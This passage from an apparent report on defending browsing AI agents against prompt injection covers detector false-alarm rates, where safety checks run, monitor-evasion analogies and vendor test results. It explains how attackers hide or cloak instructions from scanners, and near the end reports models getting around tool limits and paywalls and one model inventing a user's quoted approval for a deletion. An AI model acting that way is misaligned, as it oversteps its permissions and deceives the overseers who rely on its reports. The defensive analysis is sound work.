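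These are the best results for any method in this section, but they are weak evidence of performance on web pages. All 3,257 papers were PDFs. Only 26 of the real documents were HTML, and two of those had no hidden instruction, far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Murray had also found most of the 113 by searching Google for well-known phrases, several of which are close to the ones on PhantomLint's list, so PhantomLint should do well on those documents.

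Murray chose the conference papers because the organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

PhantomLint checks suspicious phrases in the page's text against the screenshot, but doesn't check words in the screenshot against the text. On LayerX's page, where the DOM held scrambled characters and the screen showed a readable command, it would probably find no suspicious phrase and so have nothing to compare. It would also miss an instruction inside a photo. To catch these, it would have to read the whole screenshot and look for words missing from the DOM, which would also flag every harmless shop photo with "Sale ends Sunday" written across it.

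PhantomLint is also too slow for an agent that takes a new snapshot every few seconds. On a 2021 laptop, it took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the real collection. Faster hardware and text recognition would help, but the method is better suited to checking documents in advance, such as job applications or papers sent for review.

### What a small false-alarm rate means on the open web

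Attacks are far more common in all these tests than on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight per million. A detector that caught every one of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean pages would raise about eight correct alarms and 1,000 false ones per million pages. The 0.1% rate is illustrative and lower than that of most detectors described here.

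The general formula for the share of alarms that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of pages with an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. In the example it comes to 0.8%, or one alarm in about 126. At the 1.35% that BrowseSafe-Guard recorded on HTML, there would be about 13,500 false alarms per million pages, and at GPT-6 Astra's 14.3%, about 143,000. Those rates come from pages that had attracted attacks or resembled them, so they may be lower on ordinary pages.

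The figure of eight per million is a lower bound, but even if the true number were 100 times as high, the detector in the example would still raise more false alarms than correct ones. The number of pages that could hurt a user may be lower, however, because many of the instructions in the survey were harmless or defensive.

Agents don't open pages at random, and their users may visit sites with more or fewer attacks than average. The data collected for *BrowseSafe++* give a rough idea of how often a detector's alarms are correct in practice. Over about a year, the production classifier flagged some 603,000 pages. After removing duplicates and adding pages found by other means, Chen and colleagues confirmed injections on only 58,036. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, at most about one in nine of its alarms would have been correct, judging by the language models' votes.

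For an agent that opens 50 pages a day, a 0.1% false-positive rate means one false alarm every 20 days. A 1.35% rate means about two every three days, and a 14.3% rate means about seven a day, enough that many people would turn the detector off.

Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline cases to a slower, stronger model. If BrowseSafe-Guard passed every HTML alarm to Claude Opus 5.5 and the two models made mistakes independently, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.05% and the detection rate to about 78%. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. A harmless note that looks like an instruction can cause a false alarm in both models, so the real false-alarm rate would probably be higher.

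## Whether safety checks must run on what the agent itself reads

Developers can avoid many of the differences between what a scanner and an agent receive by checking the content the agent actually reads instead of a separately fetched copy. A check on the right content can still miss an attack, though, and scanning the page source has its own uses.

### Network monitors and the machines they protect

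Security engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examines network intrusion detection systems, which copy a network's traffic and search it for signs of attack.

Such a monitor usually runs on its own machine, so it has to predict what the protected computers will do with each packet, a small unit of data sent over a network. The prediction can fail because the monitor is at a different point on the network, receives the packet at a different time, or handles damaged packets differently. A protected computer may also run out of memory and drop a packet, which the monitor cannot easily detect.

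An attacker can exploit a mismatch in either direction. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at the word "teapot", and the attacker sends the word one letter per packet. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds an "x" in a faulty packet that the monitor accepts and the protected computer discards. The monitor reads "teaxpot" while the computer reads "teapot". In an evasion attack, the computer accepts a packet that the monitor discards, so the monitor might read "teaot".

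Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products and could evade all of them. None detected the test attack when it arrived in fragments, although fragments are a normal part of internet traffic. In one product, RealSecure, the replay tool skipped some of the checks that the detection engine made, so an administrator could read a different conversation from the one the engine had searched.

Many of the flaws were ordinary bugs, but others had no obvious solution unless the monitor had a second source of information about which packets the protected computer had accepted. Developers of AI agents are better placed because their own software assembles what the agent reads and can give a checker a copy.

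### The argument and its weak points

The argument for checking the observation has four premises.

1. A check is evidence only about the content it examined.
2. A separate copy of a page can differ from the agent's observation in representation, time or visitor.
3. An attacker who controls the page can often choose the difference.
4. The agent's software can capture the observation and have it checked before the model's next action takes effect.

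If all four hold, a developer who expects deliberate attacks should check the observation.

The first premise needs a qualification, since a check on one copy is good evidence about another copy with the same content. If S is the scanner's view and A the agent's, a clean result for S covers A when

A − S = ∅

that is, when the agent receives nothing that the scanner lacked. A plain page that never changes and goes to every visitor in the same form would meet this condition for an agent that reads extracted text. (Even then, the extractor could put the words in a different order and change their meaning.)

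However, nobody can confirm that the condition holds without a copy of what the agent read. A developer who has that copy can check it directly, or compare the file the agent downloaded with the one the scanner examined. If the two files are identical, an agent that works only from that file can rely on the scanner's result. Comparing screenshots is of little use, because a rotating banner is enough to make them differ.

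How much the location of the check matters depends on the attacker. Let q be the share of attacks that are present in the scanner's copy and d the share of those that the detector catches, so the scanner catches qd of all attacks. For a check on the observation, q is 1. BrowseSafe-Guard caught 98.0% of attacks in HTML and 93.8% in Markdown. If those rates carried over, scanning a separate HTML copy would beat checking an agent's Markdown observation when

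0.980q > 0.938

or when q is above about 0.957. That is plausible for the crude instructions that make up most of the public surveys, since people usually write those straight into the page. An attacker who cloaks the page, or adds the text after the scan, can bring q down to zero. The case for checking the observation therefore rests mainly on attackers who know that a scanner exists.

The fourth premise is true for a company that runs its own agent, but often not for an outside security firm, which may have access to the page or the network traffic but not to the model's input.

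"What the agent reads" is also ambiguous when one model prepares a page for another. Suppose a small model condenses the teapot page to three lines and the main model reads only those. A check on the three lines could miss an instruction on the full page that had already changed the summary. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed BrowseSafe to remove all AI-written summaries and notes from a tool's output and scan the raw content, because an attacker could place text where a summariser tends to overlook it. Since the small model also reads the page, safety checks have to cover its input as well as the main model's.

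### Which check closes which gap

The table compares four places to run a safety check. "Yes" means the check gets the content or evidence it needs, though it may still miss an attack. The last column covers a comparison of the agent's observation with a rendering of what a person could read in the same browser.

| Problem | Source scan | Separate rendering | Check on the agent's observation | Comparison with the person's view |
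|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script adds text after loading | no | yes, if it waits long enough | yes | only if the text is invisible |
| A style rule hides text that the agent reads | the text, but perhaps not the hiding | yes | the text, but perhaps not the hiding | yes |
| The agent reads words in a picture | no | yes, with text recognition | yes, if it accepts pictures | only if a person can't read them |
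| The site sends the agent its own version | no | only if the site takes it for the agent | yes | only with a separate visit as a person |
| The page changes before the agent reads it | no | no | yes | only if the new text is invisible |
| The page changes after the agent reads it | no | no | only if repeated before the action | only if repeated before the action |
| Text after the # in the address reaches the model | no | no | yes, if it covers the model's whole input | no |
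| A person can read something that the agent never receives | no | no | no | yes |
| An instruction is in plain sight | yes | yes | yes | no |

Checking the agent's observation closes the most gaps, but it can't detect content the agent never received. If the agent doesn't receive the text "Sale ends Sunday" on the teapot's photo, it may tell the shopper that there is no hurry. Nothing in the observation is malicious, so an ordinary injection detector would have nothing to flag.

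A check can run on what the agent reads and still stop few attacks. Anthropic published figures, now about a year old, from tests of its Chrome extension with Claude Opus 4.5, in which an automated attacker got 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Both sets of safeguards included classifiers, so most of the gain came from better classifiers and a better response when they flagged an attack.

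### What a source scan keeps

Rendering and text extraction discard evidence such as scripts and style rules. Ptacek and Newsham describe a similar trade-off. A detector that works from the protected computer's own logs has a reliable account of what happened there, but it has no access to low-level network events.

The WebSentinel tests showed that a page's code can reveal pixel changes that a screenshot detector nearly always misses. This is a good reason to give the checker more than the agent's screenshot, but the checker doesn't need a separate copy of the page. The agent's browser can supply the markup from the moment it took the screenshot, and the checker can examine both.

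A separate source scan is still useful because it can run before the agent opens a page, and one result can serve many users if the page stays the same. It can also find an instruction in a collapsed panel that no agent has opened. It is also hard to replace in research. Khodayari and colleagues searched an archive covering 1.2 billion addresses, and having an agent visit each one would have been far more expensive.

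### Instructions in plain sight

Comparing what people and agents see on a page does not catch a malicious instruction shown openly to both. Chaikin and Sahib found that the AI browser Fellou had some resistance to hidden instructions but passed visible page text to its model in a way that let the text override the user's request. Asking Fellou to open a page containing such text was enough to trigger this, even without asking for a summary.

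A check on what the agent reads does receive such an instruction but may not recognise it. Zhang and colleagues measured how wording affects detection across more than 20 detectors. Average balanced accuracy, which gives attacked and clean pages equal weight, was 84.9% for blunt commands. It fell to 77.1% for instructions worded like office procedures and 74.6% for those that resembled ordinary site text. Attacks in languages other than English were also hard to detect, at 76.0%.

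### What happened when ad blockers turned to pixels

Ad blockers have already moved from inspecting markup to inspecting pixels. They traditionally relied on lists of web addresses and markup patterns, and publishers responded by changing their markup. Facebook repeatedly rearranged the HTML behind its "Sponsored" label, which made the blockers' text searches fail but left the label looking the same to people.

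Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, concluded that an ad blocker has to classify the rendered page to avoid being fooled by tricks in the markup. A blocker that works from the markup has to imitate the browser's rendering closely, and publishers can exploit every difference. For example, they can cut a logo into several image files that look whole on the screen. This supports checking what the reader receives.

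The researchers then attacked seven visual detectors, which used image matching, text recognition or neural networks. They made small changes to advertisements, to the logos that identify advertisements, or to the page around them. All but one of the attacks worked 100% of the time. The other, a single pattern that an advertising network could apply to all its advertisements on the BBC's site, worked 95% of the time. In another attack, a picture that one Facebook user posted made a detector hide another user's harmless post.

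Tramèr and colleagues describe the result as one arms race replacing another. Attackers can try the same approach on a check that reads an agent's screenshots, but two differences help the defender. First, an AI company can keep its classifier on its own servers, whereas an ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so publishers can download and study it. Second, an altered picture has to fool the check and still steer the agent's model, while an advertisement, which is meant for people, only has to fool the blocker.

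Neither difference makes a visual check safe, but checking the page source instead would make the check vulnerable to markup tricks again. An agent that works from screenshots still needs a check that can read them, preferably alongside one that reads the markup.

As the hidden Facebook post suggests, outsiders can also use a defence to block harmless content. Ptacek and Newsham warned that if a monitor automatically cut off any address that seemed to be attacking, someone could forge an attack that appeared to come from an important server and get that server disconnected. BrowseSafe withholds a whole page if it flags any part of it, so a single hostile review could keep agents away from the teapot shop. Removing only the review would do less damage, provided the detector had found the whole attack.

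### Time, money and late verdicts

Checking every observation takes more computation than scanning a page once. Zhang and colleagues note that a complex task can require dozens or hundreds of tool calls, each of which may return untrusted content. BrowseSafe limits the computation with a model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Checking images can be slower. On the desktop computer that Tramèr and colleagues used, text recognition took about a tenth of a second per image, which added up to 14 seconds on some websites.

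Running the check while the main model plans its next step hides some of the delay. If the check takes c seconds and planning takes p, the extra wait is

max(0, c − p)

The desktop agent that Xu timed took about 6.5 seconds between a screenshot and the following action. BrowseSafe's check takes less than a second, so running it during that gap would add no waiting. A large model that needed 23 seconds would add about 16.5 seconds per step, or more than 27 minutes over 100 steps.

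False alarms also build up over a long task. At BrowseSafe's 1% target, if errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 100 clean observations would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰

or about 63%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system that recovers well from interruptions could accept a rate of 5% or even 10% in return for catching more attacks. On a task of that length, such a system would be interrupted several times.

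A model that plans during the check may already have read the page when the verdict arrives, so the protection depends on holding back the action until the check has finished. Ptacek and Newsham call a defence "fail-open" if its failure leaves the system running without protection. An agent that carries on when its check times out is fail-open, and an attacker could try to exploit this by making a page slow to check. An agent that waits is safer but may get stuck. In either case, the page can change between the verdict and the click, so the developer also needs the last-moment check for changes that Jiang and colleagues propose.

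### Where developers put their checks

Anthropic's description comes closest to the rule that safety checks must run on what the agent itself reads. Its classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context window, which is the full input the model works from. They check for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements. Anthropic also trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injected instructions and rewards it for refusing to follow them.

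In September 2026, Anthropic published newer figures with the release of Claude Fable 5.1. The test made ten attempts at each of 110 browser scenarios that the models had not seen in training. The attacks appeared in screenshots or in text the agents read from a page. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, one of its products that can use a browser, first without safeguards and then in "auto mode", which combines probes for prompt injection with a classifier that approves or blocks actions.

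| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

These rates are low, and Cowork users don't face the ones without safeguards, because the product always runs the probes. But if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 110 would still be compatible with a vulnerable share of up to about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also reused attacks that red teamers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who could adapt to auto mode might do better.

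The results also can't show whether the probes or the action classifier contributed more, since auto mode includes both. In a separate injection test of Fable 5.1, turning on the probes left the attack success rate unchanged at 0.07%. Only two attempts had succeeded without them, so the probes could hardly have lowered the rate.

Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 came after the session had switched to a fallback model, as it does for some sensitive subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, or about 121, and 20 attacks succeeded against it, roughly one in six. In sessions without a switch, about 0.9% of attacks succeeded. The sessions that switched may have contained different kinds of attack, so the difference in rates may not come from the models alone. Still, a user who chooses Fable 5.1 may get the older Opus 4.8's resistance to attacks.

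The Decoder had earlier reported that no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios and that Anthropic considered the model nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. But in the September test, attacks worked in seven of the 110 scenarios when Opus 5 ran without safeguards. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

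Perplexity's published design, BrowseSafe (Zhang et al.), runs its check when a tool returns a result to the agent. Developers mark each tool that can return untrusted content, such as web pages, emails or calendar entries, and the detector runs whenever the agent uses a marked tool. BrowseSafe does not cover images, but its successor does. Its scores measure how often it recognises an attack, not how often attacks succeed against Perplexity's browser, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's.

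*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) covers Gmail, Docs and Google's other Workspace products, not a browsing agent. It lists three rule-based defences: asking the user to confirm, sanitising web addresses, and limits on which tools an assistant may use one after another. Google can update these quickly when a new attack appears. It also uses trained detectors, a language model with special instructions, and a version of Gemini trained to ignore injected commands. Google runs simulated attacks with and without each defence, but Gavish doesn't give success rates or specify which version of the content the detectors receive.

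Zhang and colleagues summarise OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, a 2025 model. OpenAI trained the model to ignore prompt injections in web pages and tool results, and blocked live connections after tool calls to limit leaks. These measures concern the model and its actions, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention a separate scan of the page. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

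To limit exposure, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave recommended in October 2025 that browsers keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and start it only when the user explicitly asks. They left Brave's own plans for a later article.

### Better models and tighter limits

Training may matter more than any outside check. Without safeguards, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded about one-twentieth as often as those on Fable 5. A well-trained model also judges the same page it reads, so a site cannot serve the check a different copy. But because the model judges the text and acts on it together, a successful injection can affect both its judgment and its actions. Even at a success rate of 0.28%, a million attempts of the same quality would produce about 2,800 successes.

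Limits on what an agent can do work no matter which version of a page it reads. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each of an agent's tools, such as fetching pages or reading files, as a path along which data can cross between trusted and untrusted areas. If the agent that reads the teapot page has no access to the user's email, nothing on the page can make it forward a message. Willison went further in an August 2026 post about coding agents, agreeing with another researcher that where an attack is possible, the only safe arrangement is a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys inside. In the case he was discussing, a classifier had let an agent start a malicious program and then blocked the command meant to stop that program.

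Such limits reduce the damage but don't make the agent's answers correct. A spending cap of £22 stops the agent from paying £24 for the teapot, but not from buying the wrong teapot for £20. A cap also wouldn't have helped the users in LayerX's test, where the assistants only gave bad advice.

Limits do help when an agent goes wrong without being attacked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The known cases had minimal effects. Requiring the user to approve every form might prevent such a mistake, but scanning for injected instructions can't, because there were none. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own fetch tool, so developers have to test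 the limits too.

A check on actions also needs reliable input. While monitoring Fable 5.1 internally, Anthropic found a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation granting it that the user had never written. The check had relied on the model's account of the conversation. To avoid this, the software has to get approval directly from the user, for instance through a button that the agent can't press.
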